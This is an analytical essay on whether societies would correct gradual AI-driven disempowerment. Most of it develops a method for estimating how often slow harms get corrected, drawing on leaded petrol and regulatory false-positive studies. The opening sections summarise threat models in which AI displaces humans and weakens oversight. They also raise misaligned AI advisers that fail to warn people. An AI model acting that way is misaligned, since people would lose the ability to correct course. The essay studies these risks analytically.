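# How often are slow harms corrected? Building an honest reference class for AI-driven disempowerment

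## The claim that slow harms get corrected

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an alternative to the more familiar scenarios in which a powerful AI system escapes human control over a short period. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and private people each hand a little more over to machines because they benefit from it, and together those decisions leave people with very little say.

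Some people expect society to notice AI-driven disempowerment and stop it. It would be a slow harm, meaning one that builds up over years or decades, which would leave time to respond. They reason that societies have reversed slow harms before and would presumably reverse this one too. That may be right, but it depends on how often such reversals happen, and people who make this argument usually don't give a number.

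### Why the process might not stop itself

Kulveit and colleagues say that markets, governments and cultures now produce results that people can, on the whole, live with, for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on people. Labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. A state depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

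From there the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles. Firms and states that keep people in the loop lose out to those that don't.
2. As the systems need people less, both holds weaken. A strike has little force against a firm that can run without the strikers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a voice.
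3. Markets and governments already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
4. Losses in one area spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that counts, and they have no route back.

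The fourth step also explains why people might not coordinate to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to rein in unhealthy ones can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Influence between institutions can also work against the public from the start, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway governments and popular attitudes.

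People might also fail to notice the harm, because they could stay rich in absolute terms while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, and ordinary measures of prosperity would look fine throughout. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the first firms and politicians to adopt AI as benefiting from it, which encourages their rivals to follow. Signs of trouble come later, when officials may not understand the systems running key services well enough to change them.

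Kulveit and colleagues conclude that AI-driven disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". These mechanisms, or correcting institutions, are the courts, elections, regulators, press, science and organised groups through which a society notices and reverses harms. If AI weakens them, a good record from the years when they worked properly is weaker evidence that future harms will be corrected. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless believe that people can still intervene.

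*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence together with the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. A loss that people later correct would not meet the second condition. It might still be very bad for those who lived through it, but it would not be the existential catastrophe that the argument is about.

### Two reasons to expect a response

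Tom Davidson argues for leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he described as very rough notes. He compares it with two faster dangers, a takeover by AI and a coup by people who control AI. With those, the evidence may arrive too late to use, and a powerful opponent will resist any response. A gradual process gives people time to study it as it happens, when they will understand it far better than they can now. They could also use powerful AI to help. And if everybody were losing everything, everybody would have an enormous incentive to fix it. 80,000 Hours lists a similar objection, that advanced AI will help humanity through gradual disempowerment if humanity avoids the other risks from AI.

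Davidson says the argument holds only if the AI that helps is not severely misaligned, meaning that its aims do not diverge badly from those of the people relying on it. He also tried to write the strongest version of the opposing story and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that version, hundreds of people across AI companies, governments and shareholders would have to coordinate. They aren't going to die, so their selfish reasons to act are modest. Popular ideologies come to deny that anything of value is being lost. Rival countries cannot check whether each other's AI systems will keep a promise, because that would mean opening up the training data and code. Davidson still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

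His exchange with commenters narrowed the disagreement a bit further. One asked why political leaders so regularly appoint and listen to bad advisers if truthful advice is enough to prevent disaster. Davidson replied that the answer might differ between a future in which everyone dies and one that is much worse than it could have been. He found it more plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people sufficiently about the second. This concession matters because a slow loss of influence looks much more like the second outcome for most of its course.

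Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In his reading, they contain only positive feedback, in which each change speeds up the next, and no negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows it down. He expects plenty of negative feedback, because people interpret what is happening to them, decide who is to blame, and organise. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier groups were, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over the use of AI. He also doubts that a single worldwide slide is likely, because the EU, China and the United States regulate AI so differently.

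Part of Jedlička's criticism seems too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at some length and give reasons why they might fail. They also discuss revolt, and expect AI-run surveillance and policing to blunt it. Jedlička acknowledges this discussion but considers it too thin. Still, he has a point that a scenario without organised opponents is incomplete, since such opponents have appeared repeatedly in the past.

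Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but by his own account the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. He also says that the outcome of a conflict over AI would be indeterminate, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades or permanently. His argument therefore supports a forecast of trouble more than a forecast of correction, and a historian could not treat a count of resistance episodes as a count of harms corrected.

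### From "often" to a frequency

Near the end of the paper, Jedlička writes that societies have so far "often avoided technological traps" by correcting themselves. He then warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging only from the cases that came through. "Often" is a claim about frequency, meaning that societies got out of a large share of the traps they walked into. Kulveit and colleagues raise an objection that makes a similar claim, that technological disruption has "usually" made people better off. Davidson cites no history for his view that people will respond well to a slow problem. But he is predicting how people behave when they have years of warning, and an obvious way to check that is to look at how they have behaved before.

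A story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told in McKinsey Quarterly explains most of the terms forecasters use for this kind of check. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school textbook, whose members guessed that they needed about two more years. He then asked one of them, an expert who had seen many such teams, how the others had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken between seven and ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess a few minutes earlier, but had not used it.

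The other teams are a reference class, a set of past cases from which one takes a frequency to forecast a new case. The 40 percent that failed to finish is the base rate, the share of the class in which the outcome occurred. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. The team's first guess came from the inside view, which uses the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic. The phrase "outside view" has since picked up wider meanings, according to *inside outside view*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, but the narrow meaning is the useful one here.

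Kulveit and colleagues, like Davidson, argue mainly by describing a mechanism, following it forward, and judging whether the result is believable. This is reasonable, and may be unavoidable for something as new as AI. But a reader who finds both stories plausible has no obvious way to choose between them, and a base rate would at least give a starting point.

The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the rates don't show which class to use. Kahneman's team belonged to the class of teams writing a new school curriculum, but also to the classes of all textbook projects, all committees of academics, and teams slightly below average in skill and resources, which is where the expert placed it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60 percent of new-curriculum teams finish and 90 percent of all textbook projects do. Both figures could be accurate,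 and the team would still belong to both classes. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them, until only the case itself remains and there is no rate.

It is very hard to choose a reference class for gradual disempowerment. It could count as a hazard from new technology, as damage that many small users do to something they share, or as an erosion of democratic accountability. These classes may have quite different records of correction, so each side can easily pick the comparison that suits it.

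A list of successes cannot show how often societies correct slow harms. People who expect correction can cite the end of leaded petrol or the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. These examples show that correction sometimes happens, but estimating a rate also requires counting the harms that were not corrected, which a list of successes leaves out. A diligent person could compile the same list whether societies correct nine slow harms in ten or one in fifty. A list of disasters has the same defect because it leaves out the successes. Combining the two lists doesn't help, since the resulting share of successes would mostly reflect how hard somebody had looked for each kind of case.

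### What a usable rate would have to specify

A researcher must first define the class of harms, using criteria that can be applied without knowing how a case turned out. For AI, it matters a lot whether the class includes harms that people have not recognised. Davidson's argument concerns a problem that people can see unfolding. Jedlička points out that some risks of a technology become clear only once it is deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. People don't try to reverse harms they haven't recognised, so a class made up only of recognised harms will probably show a higher rate of correction than slow harms in general. An optimist who applies that higher rate to AI assumes that people will recognise disempowerment in time.

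It also matters who, if anyone, corrected the harm. Some harms end because a regulator, a court or a mass movement stops them. Others end because the system causing them collapses. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Such a collapse ends the harm, but it is poor evidence that societies notice harms and respond to them. For AI, it also matters whose influence must survive. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If a few hundred officials and executives kept control, humanity as a whole would not have been disempowered, but nearly everyone else would still have lost their say.

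The degree of correction also needs a definition. Kahneman's team finished its textbook after eight years, but according to *The outside view*, an online chapter on the subject, nobody ever used it. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the test was a finished book or a book used in classrooms. The same problem arises with slow harms whenever a government passes a law and the damage continues. A workable definition of correction is a reversal or lasting containment of the harm, judged by a threshold and a length of time that the researcher fixes in advance. If they aren't fixed in advance, the researcher can too easily adjust the threshold to classify a half-solved problem the way they prefer.

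Whether a harm counts as corrected can depend on the deadline. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021, so the world corrected that harm within a hundred years but not within fifty. Davidson imagines gradual disempowerment playing out over years, so a high rate of correction within a century would be little reassurance if the rate within ten years were low.

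A usable claim would take roughly this form: of the slow harms that a given record listed by a given year, X percent fell below a stated threshold within Y years through deliberate action, and stayed there for Z years. Neither Davidson nor Jedlička offers such a figure, and Kulveit and colleagues don't offer one for the opposite view.

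## Choosing cases without looking at how they ended

The easiest way to find cases for estimating a rate of correction is to think of a few and ask other people for more. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, built its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* this way. The project is a collection of cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The aim is to learn when such concerns can outweigh a large incentive, which bears on how people might treat dangerous AI. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and answer a set of questions about it.

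A case enters AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, because somebody resisted the technology. In October 2023, the list had three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose. Another eleven had not yet been investigated, including airships, fracking and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

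A list like this can teach a lot about how resistance works. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which discusses the three investigated cases, scientists have a lot of influence while a technology is young. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong and rarely thank them for approving something good. When a country stops building nuclear plants, it stops learning how to build them cheaply, which makes the next plant harder to justify.

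AI Impacts' list of fourteen examples can't show how often resistance to a technology succeeds. It covers nuclear power only in countries that held back, such as Italy, which banned nuclear plants. France built them but isn't counted as a failure of resistance. The list also omits technologies that went ahead everywhere despite opposition. AI Impacts doesn't claim to have measured a success rate, but readers may still infer from the examples that societies are quite good at resisting technologies.

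Resisting a technology also isn't the same as correcting a harm. AI Impacts estimates that forgoing nuclear power leads to between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths a year, and according to the essay on the three cases, public support for the current nuclear safety regime is gravely mistaken. On that view, the resistance was itself a slow harm. The biggest doubt in the essay is about how tempting these technologies were, because much of their benefit would have gone to the public, and it isn't clear that any company or government was giving up a fortune.

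### How much a list can inflate the rate

Suppose that societies correct a fraction c of all slow harms. Somebody compiling a list includes each corrected harm with probability a and each uncorrected one with probability b. Corrected harms on the list then amount to ac of all harms, and uncorrected ones to b(1 − c), so the share of the list that consists of corrected harms is:

ac / (ac + b(1 − c))

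In an invented example, societies correct 300 of 1,000 harms, so c is 30 percent. The compiler remembers six in ten of the corrected harms (a = 0.6) and one in ten of the others (b = 0.1). The list then has 180 corrected harms and 70 uncorrected ones. Its correction rate is 72 percent, even though every entry is accurate and the list includes many failures.

The formula is simpler in odds. The true odds of correction are c to 1 − c, here 3 to 7, and the odds on the list are the true odds multiplied by a/b. A longer list is no closer to the true rate if a/b stays the same. A compiler who works half as hard and halves both probabilities gets 90 corrected harms and 35 uncorrected ones, which is still 72 percent. Nobody can work out the true rate from the list without knowing a/b. A list that shows 72 percent fits a true rate of 56 percent if the compiler was twice as likely to include corrected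 harms as uncorrected ones, 30 percent if six times as likely, and 11 percent if twenty times.

The ratio could also fall below one. Disasters attract historians and journalists, so a list drawn from books about catastrophes would make correction look rarer than it is. In AI Impacts' collection, b is zero by design, so every case is a success whatever the true rate of correction. The only general remedy is to make a and b equal, which requires a rule that finds cases the same way however they ended.

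### Three studies retested

Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which is the outcome a study tries to explain. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested three well-known arguments that she thought suffered from it, using more cases or more years.

Geddes tested the argument that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. But many slow-growing countries elsewhere also repressed labour. Across the developing world, repression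 accounted for only 7 percent of the variation, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

East Asian economies grew by 5.2 percent a year on average and African ones by 1.0 percent, so choosing East Asia came close to choosing high growth, even though selecting by region looks neutral. A researcher could make the same mistake with slow harms by sampling only those that became the subject of an international treaty.

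Geddes then turned to *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military threats help set off revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the kind of landowning class and peasant villages that the theory requires. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also lost territory or been invaded, and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. No revolution followed seven of these defeats. Two revolutions, in Mexico and Nicaragua, happened without a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

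Her last example is a claim that a society would correct a slow harm. The economist Albert Hirschman had studied inflation in Chile and suggested that it would come under control as rival groups saw that their competition was futile and politicians understood the problem. His figures ended in 1961. Inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent in 1960, then risen to 10 percent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that inflation went back up, with no sign that anyone had learned anything.

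### The replies to Geddes

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted that selection bias is common and potentially serious but disputed all three retests. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly set aside the revolutions in Mexico and Bolivia. Geddes tested the theory where Skocpol didn't expect it to hold, without arguing that the limit was a bad one.

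On labour repression, they pointed out that studying only high-growth countries should make the relationship between repression and growth look weaker. The countries in that group with little repression will mostly be ones that grew for some other reason. In a made-up data set they used to show the effect, dropping the low-growth cases cut the slope from 0.77 to 0.18. Geddes had found a stronger relationship in the high-growth group, so something else probably explained her result. They suspected that her comparison of more advanced countries left out relevant exporters such as Thailand, and that she had misread Chile and Argentina.

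On Chile's inflation, they thought that stopping at an unusual year produces error, but not in a predictable direction. They also defended Hirschman. Geddes had cut the part of a quotation from him that included the possibility that the groups learn nothing and "nothing is resolved".

Geddes's table of Latin American wars and revolutions contradicts Skocpol only if a threat must always lead to revolution, or if revolution can never happen without one. If threats merely make revolution more likely, we should compare how often it happened with and without a defeat. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, made that comparison, which Geddes had not. One of the eight defeats led to revolution. To estimate the rate without a defeat, Sekhon took the four countries that appeared nowhere else in the table, divided their quiet years into about 34 twenty-year blocks, and added the two revolutions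 that had no defeat before them. That gives a rate of about one in eighteen, or about one in thirty-four using the quiet years of all nine countries.

So the same table may support the theory it was supposed to undermine. The support is weak because the first figure is based on a single revolution, and Sekhon was unsure how to test whether the difference could be due to chance. He also agreed with Geddes that Skocpol's way of picking cases was flawed.

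Collier and Mahoney's point about direction concerns the estimated effect of a cause. A rate of correction is a base rate, which is a simpler quantity, and nobody in this exchange denied that selecting on the outcome distorts it as the formula above describes. Collier and Mahoney's point about Skocpol's limits does apply to a rate of correction, because a rate from one kind of harm may not hold for another, and adding more cases won't fix that. Sekhon's calculation shows that the size of the rate depends on what counts as a single case. He notes that counting every quiet year separately would make the chance of revolution without defeat smaller still. But that would unfairly compare the chance of revolution in one year with the chance in the twenty years after a defeat.

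There is still a good argument for studying successes on their own. *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, a book on qualitative methods, discusses a textbook example with invented data in which 82 percent of high-earning business graduates had taken three or four accounting courses. A researcher who looked only at high earners would notice this immediately. But a student deciding whether to take the courses needs to know what share of those who took them became high earners, and the 82 percent figure doesn't show this. Someone forecasting whether AI-driven disempowerment will be corrected likewise needs to know what share of similar harms were corrected.

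### Harms that nobody could have corrected

If the sample must include failures, it needs a rule for which ones to count. Counting every year in which a country had no revolution as a failure would make revolutions look extremely rare. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include cases where the outcome did not occur only if it was possible.

In practice, the researcher includes a negative case if at least one of the conditions thought to cause the outcome was clearly present, and excludes it if something made the outcome impossible, even when other conditions favoured it. *Analytic Induction for Social Research* gives the example of protests against austerity measures required by the International Monetary Fund. The countries without protests could be drawn from all poor countries, only those with large debts, or only those on which the Fund had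 imposed severe terms. Each narrower group has fewer countries and presumably a higher rate of protest.

Deciding which cases are relevant takes judgment. *Appendix F*, a methodological note in a study of government intervention, tries to apply the principle to variables that come in degrees. Setting the cutoff at each variable's median, and then at its average, excluded only a negligible number of cases. The note also objects that subjective decisions about relevance might hide interesting cases.

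For slow harms, the principle would exclude cases in which correction was never possible. Sometimes this seems right. If a species was already extinct when people first noticed its decline, no regulator or mass movement could have saved it, so the case is little evidence of how well they respond. But correction can also be impossible because no court, press or organised group was able to act. Excluding those cases would remove exactly the failures that Kulveit and colleagues are worried about, and the resulting correction rate would describe only societies that could still respond.

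Forecasting also has a different purpose from Mahoney and Goertz's work. They wanted to test explanations, and a case that could not have ended differently is a poor test. A forecaster has to allow for the chance that the new case is one of these. Suppose that out of 100 harms, 40 were impossible to correct from the start and societies corrected 30 of the other 60. The correction rate is 50 percent among correctable harms and 30 percent overall. A forecaster can use the 50 percent if they know that AI-driven disempowerment will be correctable. Otherwise, they should multiply the 50 percent by the probability that it will be correctable. If that probability is 60 percent, the same as the correctable share of the 100 harms, the result is 30 percent.

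A reasonable compromise is to exclude a harm only on evidence that was available when it began, to explain each exclusion, and to report the correction rate with and without the exclusions. Almost any failure looks inevitable in hindsight, so a researcher who excludes failures for that reason will find a very high rate of correction.

### Rules for counting

The removal of lead from petrol can be counted as one case or as one case per country. Either unit can be defensible, but it has to be the same for every harm, and it should match the forecast. If societies corrected only leaded petrol out of ten harms, the rate of correction is 10 percent. Counting leaded petrol separately for 190 countries, while leaving the other nine harms as single cases, raises the rate to 190 out of 199, or 95 percent. AI Impacts' list mixes units in a similar way, with geoengineering as a single worldwide case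 and genetically modified crops entered for "some countries". The worldwide harm is the right unit for forecasting whether humanity as a whole keeps its influence. Country cases are more useful for forecasting whether a given country's citizens keep theirs, provided the list includes the countries that failed to correct the harm.

Each case also needs a starting date that doesn't depend on what happened later. The leaded petrol case could start in 1923, when the fuel went on sale, or in the year a government first restricted it. Dating cases from the first restriction would exclude harms that no government ever restricted, because they would have no starting date. A measured change is better, such as the fall in a country's democracy score that the research project V-Dem uses to date the start of democratic backsliding.

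The sampling frame, the list or record from which the researcher draws cases, should ideally date from before the outcomes were known. It helps if somebody compiled it for another purpose. The sociologist Allan Mazur, for instance, started from old warnings about technology, whether or not they had turned out to be right. The researcher should then take every case in the frame or a random sample, and not add famous cases that are missing from it, because they are usually famous for how they ended.

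The threshold for correction can greatly change the number of corrections counted, as the inflation figures that Geddes reprints from Hirschman show. If correction means getting inflation below 10 percent for a year, Chile corrected its inflation five times between 1932 and 1961, but it never did so if inflation has to stay below 10 percent for five years in a row. An analyst who chooses a definition after looking at the figures could honestly report either result.

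The researcher should fix the time horizon in advance too, and it's worth reporting the rate for several.

Finally, cases that influence each other provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Bolivia accounts for four of the eight military defeats in Geddes's table, and Bolivia and Peru lost two of those wars together. Countries that gave up leaded petrol could copy each other's laws and buy from the same refiners. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n cases whose outcomes have an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. For 190 countries, that is about two independent cases if the correlation is 0.5, and only about ten if it is 0.1. A researcher who treats the 190 countries as independent will report too precise a rate, because the data effectively describe one episode.

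### Harms that nobody recognised

All these rules can select only harms that somebody wrote down. A harm that nobody has recognised won't appear in lists of warnings, government statistics or history books, so even a careful researcher can't include it in a sample.

Geddes gives a related example in which even a random sample misleads. She imagines that some sixteenth-century states failed to adopt a military innovation and that their neighbours conquered and absorbed them. A random sample of eighteenth-century states would then show the innovation in all of them and no sign that it had mattered, because the states without it were gone. A sample of slow harms similarly leaves out those that nobody recognised, and none of these was deliberately corrected. People may stop an unrecognised harm by accident, for instance when a product goes out of fashion, but they can't set out to correct it.

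Counting only recognised harms inflates the correction rate by an amount that depends on how many harms go unrecognised. If a fraction u of slow harms goes unrecognised, and societies deliberately correct a fraction r of the recognised ones, the overall rate is r(1 − u). With r at 50 percent, the overall rate is 40 percent if one harm in five goes unrecognised and 25 percent if half do. Nobody knows u, because unrecognised harms can't be counted.

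Researchers may be able to estimate the minimum share of past harms that went unrecognised at the time. They could pick a year, say 1950, list all the harms now known to have been under way then, and check how many of them anybody had recognised by that year. The unrecognised share would be a minimum because the list would omit harms that are still unrecognised. Better science may have lowered the share since 1950, although new technologies also bring new harms.

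Plenty of people have written about gradual disempowerment before it has happened, but the public and governments may still not recognise it. In the pessimistic story that Davidson wrote to test his own view, popular ideologies deny that anything of value is being lost. A fair comparison would use past harms at the same stage, when a few specialists had described the danger and most people had not accepted it.

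### Harms that are still running

In her table, Geddes put El Salvador, Peru and Guatemala in brackets because each had a long peasant insurgency that had not led to revolution but still might. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Any sample of slow harms will have many censored cases, since harms that began recently have had little time to end.

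This example uses ten invented harms, each timed from its own starting date. Societies correct two of them at year 5, one at year 12 and one at year 20. Observation of three others stops while they are still running, one at year 8 and two at year 15. The last three are still uncorrected when the study ends at year 40.

Observation stopped early for three of the ten harms. If we count these as failures, four out of ten harms were corrected, or 40 percent, but this assumes that a harm uncorrected at year 8 will stay uncorrected. Dropping them raises the rate to four out of seven, or 57 percent. That makes correction look easier than it was, because it ignores that these harms ran for 8 or 15 years without correction.

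The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, counts each case for as long as somebody observed it. Each time a correction happens, the method calculates what share of the harms still running and under observation escaped correction. It then multiplies those shares together.

| Year | Harms running and observed | Corrected | Share not corrected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
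| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 69% × 3/4 = 51% |

Only seven harms remain in the count at year 12, because societies have corrected two and observation of another stopped at year 8. By year 20, the two whose observation stopped at year 15 have also left the count. An estimated 51 percent of harms remain uncorrected after year 20, so the estimated rate of correction is 49 percent. It stays there until year 40 because no more corrections happen. The same table gives estimated rates of 20 percent within ten years and 31 percent within fifteen.

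With so few cases, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 85 percent, which is too wide to justify putting much weight on the 49 percent estimate.

The method also assumes that harms that stopped being observed were about as likely to be corrected afterwards as those still under observation. This could easily be false, because an agency might stop publishing figures when the problem is nearly solved, or because the government finds the figures embarrassing. If societies never corrected any of the three harms that stopped being observed, the true share would be 40 percent, and if they corrected all three by year 40, it would be 70 percent. When observation stops for a reason connected with the harm, that range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate.

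A harm that ends because the society around it collapses should be counted as a separate outcome rather than as censored, because its outcome is known and deliberate correction can no longer happen. Suppose the two harms that left at year 15 had ended this way. Treating them as censored would mean assuming that they might have gone on to be corrected like the others, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would still be 49 percent. Treating collapse as a separate outcome lowers the estimate to 43 percent.

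## Warnings about technology, sampled three ways

Old warnings about health and the environment are useful for estimating how often slow harms are corrected. Scientists have had decades to find out which were true, and several researchers have already collected them. They also make a good comparison for gradual disempowerment, which is still mostly a warning.

To estimate how often harms are corrected, we need to count true warnings, both those governments acted on and those they ignored. Three well-known collections cover different combinations of true and false warnings, heeded and ignored, and their headline figures seem to conflict. In the first, governments ignored every warning. In the second, only four of 88 supposed false alarms were really false. In the third, 13 of 31 warnings were false.

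### True warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes of case studies about hazards that someone spotted early. The 2001 volume had 14 cases, including asbestos, mad cow disease and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner call all 14 false negatives, meaning that warnings existed but governments took no preventive action. The editors chose failures because they wanted to learn from them, so we can't infer from these cases how often governments heed warnings in general.

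The agency's volumes also mostly document late action, which sometimes corrects a harm even after early warnings were ignored. Governments eventually phased out the main ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, for example.

Lead in petrol, one of the 2013 cases, shows how late correction can be. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* traces the warnings back to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the effect on public health. The company's chief chemist replied that it had, very seriously, although it had no experimental data.

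In October 1924, five workers who made the lead additive at a plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and New York State banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The president of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". Ethyl then announced that it would stop sales while a committee of scientists studied the question.

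The committee had seven months and examined 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never continued the investigation. It recommended a limit on additive per gallon, which Ethyl readily accepted, and this removed the pressure for the regulations the committee had called for.

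For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all the research on the additive. Robert Kehoe, the industry's main expert, found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the additive and in villagers far from any industry. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and fairly harmless. Independent scientists didn't show until the 1960s and 1970s that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

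By the end of 1925, within four years of the first warning, there had been a state ban, a national conference, a halt to sales and an expert inquiry. Lead emissions still grew for decades afterward, and by the mid-1970s American cars were releasing roughly 200,000 tonnes a year. Someone counting official responses at the end of 1925 could easily have called this case a success. Only measuring the lead itself would have shown that nobody had corrected the harm.

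Needleman and Gee put the delay between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs in the United States and Europe at 50 to 70 years. For the world it was 96 years, because Algeria didn't stop using leaded petrol until 2021. As late as 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Optimists can therefore cite leaded petrol as a corrected harm, and pessimists as an ignored warning, without either getting the facts wrong.

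### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A collection of ignored warnings leaves out cases where governments acted but shouldn't have. While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but no suitable ones emerged. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a systematic search for such cases, and Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists every case found.

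They defined a regulatory false positive as a case that meets two conditions:

- Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels count, but a decision to do more research doesn't.
- Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose the risk they had suspected. On the scale that Hansen and Tickner use, high confidence starts at 67 percent.

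To find candidates, they searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, most of them from a few books and articles. For each one they looked for reviews by international scientific bodies, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles if neither existed. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

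| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Real risk of a kind the critics had left out | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't have this effect in humans. American regulators also stopped approving new uses of food irradiation for about two decades, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The remaining two cases concern diseases rather than technologies. In 1976, the US government vaccinated 40 million people against swine flu, but the expected epidemic never came. In 1971, the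 US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the crop. The disease returned but did far less damage than it had in 1970.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought their question was excellent but argued that they labelled highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, statistical associations as proven causes, and assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that a risk from dioxin was real. Under these criteria, even a nonexistent risk could be classified as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

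Some of the verdicts support Cox. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, although a US government assessment found no known damage to most forests. That standard is lenient, since critics were partly disputing the size of the problem. The list also counts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. But Hansen and Tickner sometimes err in the other direction. They class mad cow disease and its human form as unsettled, even though the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume treated mad cow disease as a true warning that governments ignored.

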